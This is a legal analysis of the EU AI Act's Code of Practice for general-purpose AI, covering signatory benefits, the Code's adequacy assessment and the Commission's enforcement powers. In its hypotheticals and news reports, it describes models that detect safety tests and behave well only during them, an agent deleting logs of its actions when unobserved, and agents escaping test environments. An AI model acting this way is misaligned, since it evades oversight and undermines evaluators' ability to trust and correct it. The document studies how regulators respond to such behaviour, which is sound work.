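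The Commission focuses on whether signatories adhere to the Code, but the AI Office must still monitor whether providers comply with the Act. The Commission describes checks on adherence as one part of that task. Even if a signatory carries out the whole Code, the Commission can request information from it and test its model.

In its guidelines, the Commission also promises signatories "increased trust", on the ground that they are open about what they do. The benefit is hard to assess, but the AI Office will probably ask signatories fewer questions and believe their answers more readily.

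Less paperwork is a more concrete benefit, and the Commission promises a "reduced administrative burden" in its general questions and answers. The promise is plausible when signing is compared with proving compliance in some other way, since a signatory can fill in the Code's standard form and doesn't have to justify its whole method. The Code is still a lot of work. *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that the Code's requirements for compliance and audit structures may conflict with a company's existing processes. A large developer that already has its own safety programme might spend more on rearranging it than it saves on justifying its method.

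The AI Office takes a cooperative approach to model providers generally, not only to signatories. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short. A company that refuses the Code is therefore unlikely to face a fining procedure as its first contact with the Office.

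### Leniency in the first year

The Commission also promised to be patient with signatories that could not implement the whole Code at once, but it worded the promise differently in two places. Its general questions and answers say the AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". Its questions and answers on signing say only that the Office will "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken, and omit the assurance about violating the Act. The signing page gives the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 as an example of work that takes time. In both versions, the Office treats such companies as acting in good faith.

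The Commission had no enforcement powers before 2 August 2026, but the duties themselves already applied, so its promise could still matter. Suppose a signatory released a model with systemic risk in December 2025 without adequate protection against theft, and fixed this the following June. It infringed Article 55(1)(d) for six months. The question is whether the Commission can fine it for that period now that it has enforcement powers.

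If the Commission keeps to what it has published, it probably won't pursue infringements that ended before 2 August 2026. In paragraph 115 of the guidelines, it says it will enforce with fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". A non-signatory could make this argument too. A signatory could add that the AI Office promised not to reproach it if it had been working on the problem in good faith.

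The first-year leniency is now over. Two milder concessions in the guidelines were also open to non-signatories. The Commission undertook to give particular consideration to companies that had not released a model with systemic risk before August 2025. It also plans, with no stated end date, to take into account that outside evaluation of models is a young field with inconsistent methods.

### Credit when the Commission sets a fine

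The European Commission says in paragraph 96 of the guidelines that, depending on the circumstances, it may treat commitments implemented in line with an adequate code as a mitigating factor when setting fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a modest reduction could save a large provider a lot of money.

Article 101(1) of the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments "made", whether or not the company kept them, but does not require it to lower the fine. Under the guidelines, the Commission offers a lower fine only for commitments that the company has carried out. A signatory that kept most of its commitments and infringed the Act through one lapse would therefore have a good case for a reduction. If it had kept none of them, it would have no such case, and the Commission could even treat the broken commitments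 as a reason for a higher fine.

The Commission has not said how much signing the Code might reduce a fine, so a model provider cannot calculate that benefit when deciding whether to sign. By comparison, the Commission's 2006 notice on leniency for cartels offers a 30% to 50% reduction to the first company that brings valuable new evidence but does not qualify for full immunity.

### Meta, xAI and the alternative to the Code

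Meta and xAI both objected to the Code's content. In a LinkedIn post explaining Meta's refusal to sign, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. At the end of July 2025, xAI announced on X that it would sign the safety and security chapter because it supported AI safety. It called other parts of the Act and the Code profoundly detrimental to innovation, and the copyright provisions clear over-reach. xAI accepted the chapter with ten commitments and refused the two with one each, so the amount of work can't have been its main concern.

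According to paragraph 95 of the guidelines, a company that relies on alternative means must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis. This compares the company's measures with each of the Code's and explains why any that differ are still sufficient. If xAI lacks the contact point for complaints that the copyright chapter asks for, for example, it could argue that Article 53(1)(c) doesn't mention one, and that under its own policy it identifies and respects rightsholders' reservations as the Act requires. Meta would have to make similar arguments for every duty that applies to its models.

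The Commission wrote that companies that do not adhere to the code "may" receive more requests for information and for access to their models, throughout the life of each model. The law firm Skadden (2025) states this more strongly, writing that not adhering "will result in" more requests. The Commission explains that the AI Office knows less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about later changes to a model. Extra requests take staff time and add legal risk, because an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine even if the company's safety measures are adequate.

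### Whether the Commission has to keep its promises

The European Commission isn't free to ignore its guidelines, even though it describes them as "not legally binding". The leading case is *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P and joined cases), which the Court of Justice decided in 2005. The Commission had fined a cartel of insulated heating pipe makers under fining guidelines it adopted after the cartel had ended. The companies argued that they were entitled to expect fines at the earlier, lower level.

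They lost, but a principle in the judgment helps signatories. When an institution publishes rules on how it will treat a certain kind of case, it limits its own discretion, even though the rules are not law. It may depart from them in an individual case only if it gives reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. Otherwise a court may find that it has breached a general principle of EU law, such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations.

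The pipe makers lost because businesses can't expect the Commission to keep the same policy forever, and they should have foreseen that fines might rise. A signatory is in a similar position. It can hold the Commission to the guidelines while they are in force, but in paragraph 116 the Commission reserves the right to amend or withdraw them. The Commission could replace these promises after a company had spent millions implementing the Code because of them, and might even apply the new policy to the company's earlier conduct.

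To rely on a legitimate expectation, a company needs precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source. The form doesn't matter, so a page on the Commission's website could qualify. "Increased trust" is too vague to count as such an assurance. The promise to focus on adherence is firmer, but a signatory would probably win on it only in an extreme case, such as the Commission refusing to look at any evidence of adherence. Even then, the court would be more likely to require a properly reasoned decision than to stop the Commission from pursuing the company.

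The Commission's most precise promise is not to "reproach" signatories for the first year. If it fined a company for a gap that the company had been working to close in December 2025, the company would have a serious argument against the fine. The Commission would point to the words "not necessarily" on its other page and say that its assurances had never been consistent. The company could reply that the Commission should not benefit from contradicting itself, but the case law requires consistent assurances, and a careful lawyer would not have relied on the more generous page alone.

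Article 101(1) of the AI Act itself requires the Commission to take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. If the Commission ignored them, the signatory could challenge the fine on that ground. Under Article 101(5), the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a signatory that thinks it got too little credit for its commitments can ask for a lower fine but risks a higher one.

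The Commission is also limited in what it can promise. Under Article 101(1) it "may" impose fines, so it can choose to be lenient about some infringements, but it has no power to waive the duties themselves. No assurance from the Commission could therefore entitle a signatory to have inadequate safety measures treated as compliance with Article 55.

### Voluntary in name only?

A company that refuses to sign the Code may have to compare itself with the Code anyway, can expect more questions, and gives up a possible reduction in any fine. The Code is therefore arguably voluntary in name only. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is so vague that the Code is the obvious standard for every company, including those that rejected it. If Kaplan is right that the Code goes beyond the Act, this objection is serious, because a company could avoid the extra requirements only by explaining,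 measure by measure, why it isn't following them.

The Commission answers that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. The burden on non-signatories comes from Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which oblige them to demonstrate that they comply. Without a Code, they would still have to explain their methods to the AI Office, and they would know less about what it expected. A regulator can also reasonably ask more questions of a company it knows less about. Meta and xAI have both used their freedom to refuse.

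The Commission is right that a company can decline the Code, sign part of it or leave it without breaking the law. But the critics have a point about the safety and security chapter in practice, because following it will often be cheaper than defending a different method. How much freedom companies have will depend on how the AI Office responds to well-argued methods that differ substantially from the Code's. If the Office accepts only methods that closely resemble the Code's, non-signatories will have to follow most of the Code without the benefits of signing it.

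## How the Code was judged adequate and how it could lose that status

Most of what the Commission offers signatories depends on the Code being adequate. For example, in its guidelines it promises to focus on adherence only for providers that follow an adequate code. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025 in an opinion, which is not binding under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It could publish a less favourable opinion later.

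### The test in Article 56(6)

Article 56(6) gives the Commission three tasks, in the amended text on EUR-Lex:

- Together with the AI Board, it regularly monitors whether participants achieve a code's objectives and whether this helps the Act to work properly.
- "Taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, it assesses whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and it regularly evaluates whether they achieve their objectives.
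- It publishes its assessment of their adequacy.

The first test is therefore whether a code "covers" the duties. Article 56(2) gives some idea of what that involves by listing four issues codes should address: how providers keep their documentation up to date, how detailed the summary of training content should be, how to identify systemic risks, and how to assess and manage them.

This is a fairly modest test. A code could cover the duty to mitigate systemic risks by setting out a reasonable procedure for it, even if some companies that followed the procedure still did too little. The same amending regulation sets a more demanding test in Article 50(7) for codes on labelling AI-generated content, where the Commission must assess whether adherence is "adequate to ensure compliance".

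The Commission also didn't require the Code to cover every issue in Article 56(2). None of the Code's twelve commitments deals with the public summary of training content under Article 53(1)(d), which is one of the four issues listed there. The Act leaves the summary's format to a template from the AI Office, so signing the Code doesn't help a provider show that it meets this duty, which it does by completing the template properly.

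### What the Commission and the Board concluded in 2025

The Commission's opinion has the reference C(2025) 5361. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission matched the Code's commitments with the corresponding parts of the Act, including those on the contents of the technical documentation (Annex XI), serious incident reporting and the cybersecurity duty.

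On safety testing, the Commission noted that the Code provides for adversarial testing and simulations, and that evaluations must be reproducible and inform the decision whether a risk is acceptable. It concluded that the Code met the requirements of Article 56(6) and contributed to the proper application of the Act. It added that the Code remained subject to monitoring and possible adaptation.

CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* says the opinion confirms that the Code "meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55". This is slightly misleading, because those articles impose requirements on companies. The Commission found that the Code covers those requirements, but a company still has to fulfil them.

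The Commission published the opinion 22 days after the Code and one day before the duties began to apply. Signatories had not had time to show how the commitments worked in practice, so the Commission could only compare the text of the Code with the text of the AI Act. The opinion is therefore good evidence that the Code covers every major duty, but weak evidence that its safety measures work.

The Board made its own assessment, as the Act then required. The European Commission reports that the Board also confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, but doesn't give the Board's reasoning. A signatory can therefore cite the Board's agreement, but can't use the Commission's summary to argue that the Board considered a particular measure sufficient.

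### How the law changed in July 2026

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, and many summaries of the changes were written while Parliament and the Council could still alter them. The adopted text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The regulation replaces all of Article 56(6) and leaves the rest of Article 56 unchanged.

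MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces the original paragraph, under which "the AI Office and the Board" assessed codes and published "their assessment". Replacing the AI Office with the Commission changes little, since the Act already treated the two as the same. The Board's loss of status matters more. It used to assess codes jointly with the AI Office, and the Act had no rule for disagreements between them. Now the Commission decides, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission may depart from that opinion, but presumably must explain why.

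The Commission encourages and facilitates the writing of codes, judges whether they are adequate, checks whether companies follow them and fines companies that infringe the Act. It may be slow to find fault with a Code it helped to produce. The Board could still make this awkward for the Commission by giving a critical opinion, but it can no longer refuse to confirm the Code.

The amendment also removed the second subparagraph of Article 56(6), which had allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy still shows these words, as a deletion.)

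### An opinion, general validity and common rules

The Act has provided for three different measures concerning a code, and accounts of the Code sometimes run them together.

| Measure | Legal basis | Effect | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion that the Code is adequate | Article 56(6) | Supports a provider that relies on the Code, without obliging anyone to follow it | In place since 1 August 2025 |
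| Implementing act giving the Code general validity | Article 56(6), second subparagraph, before the amendment | Never defined in the Act | No sign that the Commission adopted one, and it no longer has the power |
| Implementing act laying down common rules | Article 56(9) | Binding detail on how every provider must meet Articles 53 and 55 | No sign that the Commission adopted one |

It is unclear what general validity would have added. The phrase also appears in Article 40(9) of the GDPR, which lets the Commission extend a data protection code of conduct approved by a national authority to the whole EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself supervises model providers throughout the EU, so there was no national approval to extend. It is also unclear whether general validity would have made the Code compulsory for Meta, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to rely on codes but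 do not require them to.

The Commission seems never to have used its power to approve the Code by implementing act. Its page on the Code mentions only the confirmation of adequacy, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert ends with the determination of 1 August 2025. Recital 41 of the amending regulation also treats such approval as unnecessary, which would be odd if the Code already had it.

Common rules would be far more intrusive. Under Article 56(9), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Commission may adopt them if a code cannot be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Code was complete when the Commission judged it adequate, so the Commission had no legal basis for common rules in 2025. Nothing suggests that it has changed its assessment since.

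Common rules differ from the common specifications in Article 41, which a provider may choose to follow in return for a presumption of conformity. Common rules would bind signatories and non-signatories alike, and Article 56(9) attaches no presumption to them. They would have to stay within the existing duties, because the Court of Justice held in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014) that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it.

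### Does the Code count as "approved"?

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to use alternative means of compliance. The Commission never approved the Code by implementing act, and since July 2026 it cannot. On a strict reading, no approved code exists or ever will, so every signatory must justify its own methods, as Meta does.

Before the amendment, that reading had some support in the text. Article 56(6) used "approve" only for the implementing act and "assess" for the judgment of adequacy, so a lawyer could fairly argue that the lawmakers meant different things by the two words. Even then, that reading would have left providers with almost no benefit from the sentence that lets them rely on codes.

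After the amendment, the strict reading is very hard to defend. When a provision allows several interpretations, the Court of Justice prefers one that gives it some practical effect, and "approved" now has an effect only if it means "assessed as adequate". Recital 41 directly supports this meaning, since under it providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate pursuant to Article 56(6)". The lawmakers evidently meant to drop a formality without taking anything away from signatories, and overlooked the word "approved" in two other articles.

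So an opinion very probably suffices. Some doubt remains because a recital cannot override an article, and this recital also gets one of its cross-references wrong. But the Commission is unlikely to raise the point against a signatory, because it would have to abandon its position since August 2025 that companies can show compliance by adhering to the Code. Conduct between August 2025 and July 2026 is, in theory, slightly more open to challenge because the old wording applied then.

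### Monitoring and revision

Since its opinion of August 2025, the Commission has still had to evaluate under Article 56(6) whether the Code achieves its objectives, which depends on the Code's results as well as its wording. One objective is to enable the AI Office to assess whether providers comply. If signatories' reports were too vague for the Office to judge their safety measures, the Code would fail to meet that objective even though it covered every duty.

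Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must, "as appropriate", encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, particularly in light of emerging standards. The Office can therefore organise a revision, but it isn't clear that the Office can rewrite the Code by itself, so a substantial update would probably need outside experts and consultation again. The first Code went through three published drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came four months after the third.

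The 2025 opinion concerned that year's text, so a revised Code would need a new assessment under Article 56(6), with a new opinion from the Board. The new text would have no recognised standing until the Commission publishes that assessment, so a signatory would be sensible to keep following the old commitments until then. The Act has no rule on whether the old version would remain adequate afterwards. The Commission could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the new assessment how long signatories may rely on the old assessment.

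There is little public sign of a formal revision in 2026. The Commission's page on the Code has the July 2025 text and no notice of a replacement, although the two-yearly review is due by July 2027. For now, the Commission is adding guidance around the Code, such as through its report on Commitment 8 and its discussions with signatories in the Taskforce. This guidance can clarify what a commitment requires, but signatories have not agreed to any new commitment it might add.

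### Whether the Commission could find the Code inadequate in 2027

Suppose in March 2027 the Commission concludes that the safety and security chapter no longer deals properly with loss of control. Signatories have been running the tests they promised, but newer models detect those tests and behave well only during them. The Commission asks the Board for its opinion, and the Board agrees that the chapter is out of date.

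Signatories could reasonably reply that the chapter still covers the subject of loss of control, and that it ties several of its measures to the state of the art, so it arguably requires better tests as soon as they exist. On this view, the fault lies with companies that kept using old methods, not with the Code. The Commission would have a stronger case if it based its finding on the Code's objectives and showed that companies that followed the chapter conscientiously were still producing evidence that was of no use to the AI Office.

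The Commission could still find the Code inadequate after 2 August 2025. That date appears in Article 56(9), on common rules, but the power to assess codes comes from Article 56(6), which sets no date. A duty to evaluate the Code regularly would also make little sense if the Commission could never change its mind.

It is much less certain whether the Commission could then impose common rules. In Article 56(9), the date appears in the clause about an unfinished code. The clause about an inadequate code follows and begins with a new "if", so the date seems not to apply to it. The purpose of the provision supports this reading, because providers would need workable rules if a code failed in 2027 just as much as they would have in 2025.

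The best argument on the other side comes from recital 117 of the Act. It puts the time limit before both conditions, so common rules are available if, by the time the Act becomes applicable, a code is unfinished or inadequate. This suggests a one-off fallback for the start of the regime. Article 50(7) gives this reading some support, because its power to adopt common rules for labelling codes has no date, and the lawmakers could have drafted Article 56(9) the same way.

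The Commission would probably win this argument, though not comfortably. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. In July 2026, almost a year after the date in Article 56(9), the lawmakers also abolished the power to approve codes but left the power to adopt common rules in place. That isn't decisive, because they also left in the sentence requiring codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. Nobody treated the Code as invalid for missing that deadline, but finishing a document late is less serious than using a power to bind companies after it may have expired.

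Common rules would take time in any case, because the Commission would have to submit a draft to a committee of member-state representatives under the examination procedure. The committee votes by qualified majority, and if it votes against the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it as it stands. Providers would have neither an adequate Code nor common rules for at least some months.

### What signatories would have to show the next day

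Article 56 provides no transitional period after a finding of inadequacy. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 would continue to apply, and a signatory would have to demonstrate by alternative adequate means that it met the duties affected by the finding. This would put it in much the same position as Meta, which did not sign the Code.

If the Commission found the Code inadequate, signatories could no longer rely on it under Article 53(4), even though that article's wording covers any code "within the meaning of Article 56" and the Code would still be one. Recital 41 confines reliance to codes assessed as adequate, and the Commission's assessment would serve no purpose if a finding of inadequacy made no difference to reliance.

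The practical consequences would depend on how much of the Code the Commission found inadequate. If it faulted only the safety and security chapter, signatories could presumably still rely on the transparency and copyright chapters, since the Commission already lets companies sign chapters separately. For the faulted chapter, a company could keep most of its existing measures and present them as its own method of compliance. It would need to explain to the AI Office why they were sufficient and add something to address the weakness the Commission had identified. If the weakness was that no available test could detect a misaligned model, any company would have great difficulty addressing it.

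Signatories would also lose the promises in the Commission's guidelines that depend on an adequate code, including the one about lower fines. Article 101(1) of the Act doesn't require the code to be adequate, so a signatory facing a fine could still claim credit for years of work on a Code that the Commission had since rejected.

Nothing in Article 56 makes a finding of inadequacy retroactive, and for most signatories it would matter only for the future. If the Code became inadequate because models changed in 2027, that would be no reason to doubt what a company did in 2026. If the Commission instead decided that the Code had been defective from the beginning, a company might have infringed Article 55 despite following every commitment, because the Commission's assessment cannot waive a legal duty. But the Commission may fine only intentional or negligent infringements, and it would struggle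 to show that a company was negligent in relying on the Commission's published assessment. The company might also be able to invoke the protection of legitimate expectations.

A signatory that disagreed with the finding could have trouble challenging it in court. Article 263 TFEU does not let companies ask the EU courts to annul opinions. The signatory could argue that this opinion has legal effects, because reliance on the Code under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) depends on it. If that argument failed, it would have to wait to dispute the finding until the Commission took a decision against it, such as a fine.

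The Commission has good reasons to avoid finding the Code inadequate. Such a finding would put companies that had cooperated in the same position as those that refused, and it would leave the AI Office's small staff to examine a separate method from each provider. It would also undermine the Commission's suggestion that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's. Unless the Code fails badly and suddenly, the Commission is more likely to revise it and invite signatories to accept the new text. The risk for a signatory would then be falling behind by keeping the old version.

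## What the Commission can do to a signatory since August 2026

All of the Commission's powers apply to companies that sign the Code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a signatory, test its model, require changes, take the model off the market and fine the company. At most of these steps, signing affects the evidence, because the company has more records to show and the Commission has more promises to compare them with. Signing helps a company least where the Commission can act on a risk without finding a breach.

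Suppose a European company with a turnover of €200 million has signed the whole Code and keeps every commitment in it. Its model, which has systemic risk, is sold to businesses as an agent that writes and runs software. In early 2027, several customers notice that the agent sometimes deletes the logs of its actions. Nobody knows whether this is a harmless quirk of its training or a sign that the model is misaligned.

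### Monitoring, complaints and alerts

The Commission has exclusive powers over model providers under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*, so a national authority worried about the agent can only ask the Commission to act.

The AI Office may monitor whether providers comply with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice" (*Article 89*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Signing therefore lets the Office also check whether a company follows the code. This is easier than checking compliance with the duties in Article 55 alone, because the Office can compare the company's conduct with a list of written measures.

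A customer can complain under Article 89(2) if it has built the model into its own AI system. The Commission asks for a signed form, the complainant's identity and enough information to assess the alleged infringement (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The complaint must allege an infringement of Articles 53 to 55, such as a failure to mitigate a systemic risk, not just a breach of the Code.

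A customer that only uses the agent has no such right, and neither does the general public. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Anyone can still write to the AI Office, but if a formal complaint led to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing them. This rule comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) ("the procedural regulation"), which governs evaluations and fining proceedings.

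The Scientific Panel may also send the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90 of the AI Act if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and, according to the recitals of the Panel's rules, have the support of at least a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 experts take part.

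The Panel can issue an alert even if a signatory adheres to the Code, because it doesn't have to suspect a breach. Deleting a few logs at one customer would hardly pose a risk at Union level, but the same behaviour at banks and hospitals in several countries might. After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers once it has informed the Board, though it doesn't have to.

### Requests for information

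Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

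The Commission can question a signatory more easily than other companies. It already knows that our company has a Safety and Security Framework and a report on its model, and it can ask for the test results behind them. If the Framework commits the company to testing whether the agent conceals its actions, the company can hardly reply that it has no results. This is awkward for a company that signed and did little, but it helps one that kept its promises, because its documents are ready and were written before the problem arose.

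The company may be able to refuse some of the Commission's questions. In *Orkem* (374/87, 1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents that help to prove an infringement, but may not force a company to admit one. If the same rule applies here, the company must say which tests it ran and hand over the results, but could refuse to say whether it had failed to mitigate the risk.

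### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

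- The first dealt with the safety and security of models, independent external evaluation, and monitoring once a model is on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
- The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office. The Commission asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law.

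The Commission seems to have chosen the recipients of its questions by how capable their models were or what they had failed to publish, not by whether they had signed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, received questions on security, external evaluation and monitoring. A company could not have answered the questions about unpublished material by signing either, because the Code has no commitment on the training summary.

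Signing makes a difference on external evaluation. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them. Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention external experts. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. A signatory that used none therefore has to explain why an exception applied, while a non-signatory could argue that its own staff's testing reflected the state of the art.

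Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking that a reply was optional. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, but risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. Article 91, which applies to models, has no separate category of simple requests that a company may ignore. Providers "shall supply the information requested", and under Article 101(1)(b) the Commission can fine a company that fails to comply with a request.

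By 9 November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO. On 6 November the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped from test environments. A request for information does not open formal proceedings, although Punto Informatico calls this one an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had not found an infringement or imposed a sanction. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that investigations were possible. No model evaluation, formal proceeding or fine had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

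This slow start fits the AI Office's preference for technical discussions, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice".

### Testing the model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a signatory's model, after consulting the Board, to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. If the model has systemic risk, the AI Office can also evaluate it to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

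A signatory can sometimes prevent the first ground from applying by answering so fully that the Commission needs no more information. The second ground depends on the risk, so full answers can't rule it out. Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company to learn about its internal tests and safeguards. A signatory can use this dialogue to go through its Framework with the Office and perhaps persuade it that a narrower test would be enough.

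The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which other software sends a model questions and receives answers, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural regulation goes into more detail. Under its Article 2, the Commission may ask for:

- access to the model's weights, another name for its parameters;
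- access to the source code and to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- internal access, up to and including every level of access that the provider's employees have;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while it is running.

The last item could matter a good deal for our company. Through an ordinary API, testers can see only that the agent deleted a log. If they can alter the system's state, they can change one thing at a time, such as whether the agent has information suggesting that somebody will read the log, and see whether it behaves differently. They might find good evidence of misalignment this way, but if they found nothing, they still couldn't certify the model as aligned.

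The Commission may also require the company to disable logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation, because a company that could read the test questions could train its model to answer them well. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, such as a connection too slow to run the tests.

The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which gives a company some protection. If the Commission only wanted to know whether the agent refuses to write malicious software, the company could argue that API access was enough and that access to the weights would needlessly risk their theft. It could also propose that evaluators work with the weights on the company's servers, since the procedural regulation provides for access to weights but does not expressly require the company to hand over a copy.

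### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, select other experts after an open call, or use the EU's procurement rules. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

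This could leave the Commission short of testers. Relatively few organisations know how to look for dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, and AI developers hire many of them. The Code adds to the problem because signatories promise to use external evaluators, who may then have had a contract with a provider too recently to be considered independent. The regulation does not automatically exclude experts with such contracts, but the Commission must take the contracts into account, and Article 92(2) still requires experts to be independent.

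Our company can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. It may also end an appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt or the expert fails to protect business secrets.

### Measures that require a breach and measures that do not

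Suppose the experts find that the agent deletes its logs far more often when it has no indication that anyone will check them. The Commission can now turn to the European Commission's *Article 93*. Under paragraph 1, "where necessary and appropriate", it may request a provider to do three things:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigate a risk, if an evaluation of the model has led to a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU;
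- (c) limit the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with a request, so the word "request" is misleading. Point (a) in effect applies only to a company in breach, because one that already complies needs no further measures. It covers documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative, but not the safety duties in Article 55. Oddly, the Commission therefore cannot use point (a) to make a company report a serious incident, although it can fine the company for not reporting it.

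The Commission can act under point (b) without a breach. Even if our company has carried out the whole Code and met every duty in Article 55, the Commission can request it to add, say, a separate monitoring system that the agent cannot alter. If the company refuses, it risks a fine for refusing, however good its earlier conduct was. Adherence to the Code helps the company only when it argues about what is necessary. It might show, for example, that it already has such a monitor planned under its Framework and will install it within a month.

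The Commission needs an evaluation before it can act under point (b). A newspaper report, or even an alert from the Panel, is not enough by itself. The concern must also be "substantiated". The General Court held in *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99, 2002), a case on antibiotics in animal feed, that EU institutions may act before a risk is fully proven but not on a purely hypothetical one. By analogy, a test in which the agent hid its actions would probably substantiate a concern, but the inability to verify a model's alignment probably would not, because that is true of every model.

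Point (c) is the most severe and the least clear. It contains no condition of its own, so read literally, the Commission could take a model off the market without either a breach or an evaluation. Recital 164, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), doesn't settle whether a breach is required. It lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways to enforce "compliance with the obligations", which suggests that a company must be in breach, but the same sentence also covers risk mitigation, which point (b) allows without a breach.

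Point (c) is best read as requiring either a serious infringement or a serious risk that milder measures cannot contain. Without either, a withdrawal could hardly be "necessary and appropriate", and it would probably breach the general principle of proportionality in EU law. Adherence to the Code is a good defence against a claim of serious infringement but a poor one against a claim of serious risk.

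A recall would also work much better for some companies than for others. Our company runs its model on its own servers and could switch it off for EU customers in an afternoon. A signatory that has published its model's weights can remove them from its website but can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

The company has some procedural protection. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law. An authority must give its exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, allow the company at least 10 working days to comment before imposing it. The Court of Justice can also review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. But under Article 278 TFEU, a challenge does not suspend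 a decision unless the court orders it, so the company might have to withdraw its model long before it won its case.

### Commitments that become binding

A signatory may prefer to settle. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue, in which a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to mitigate the risk. Under Article 93(3), the Commission may make that offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A signatory could turn some of its promises under the Code into precise commitments with dates and get a formal decision that ends the matter, which the Code does not provide.

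Even after the decision, the Commission may reopen the proceedings under Article 6(2) of the procedural regulation if the company breaks its commitments, if it supplied incomplete or misleading information, or if the systemic risks change significantly. The last condition is broad, given how fast AI changes.

The Commission's power to fine the company merely for breaking a binding commitment is less certain. Article 101(1)(c) covers failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and a company offers a commitment before the Commission has requested a measure. Article 74 of the DSA, by contrast, expressly allows fines on online platforms for breaking binding commitments. The AI Act has no such wording, so the Commission would be safer reopening the case and fining the company for an underlying infringement, or formally requesting the same measure and fining the company if it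 refused.

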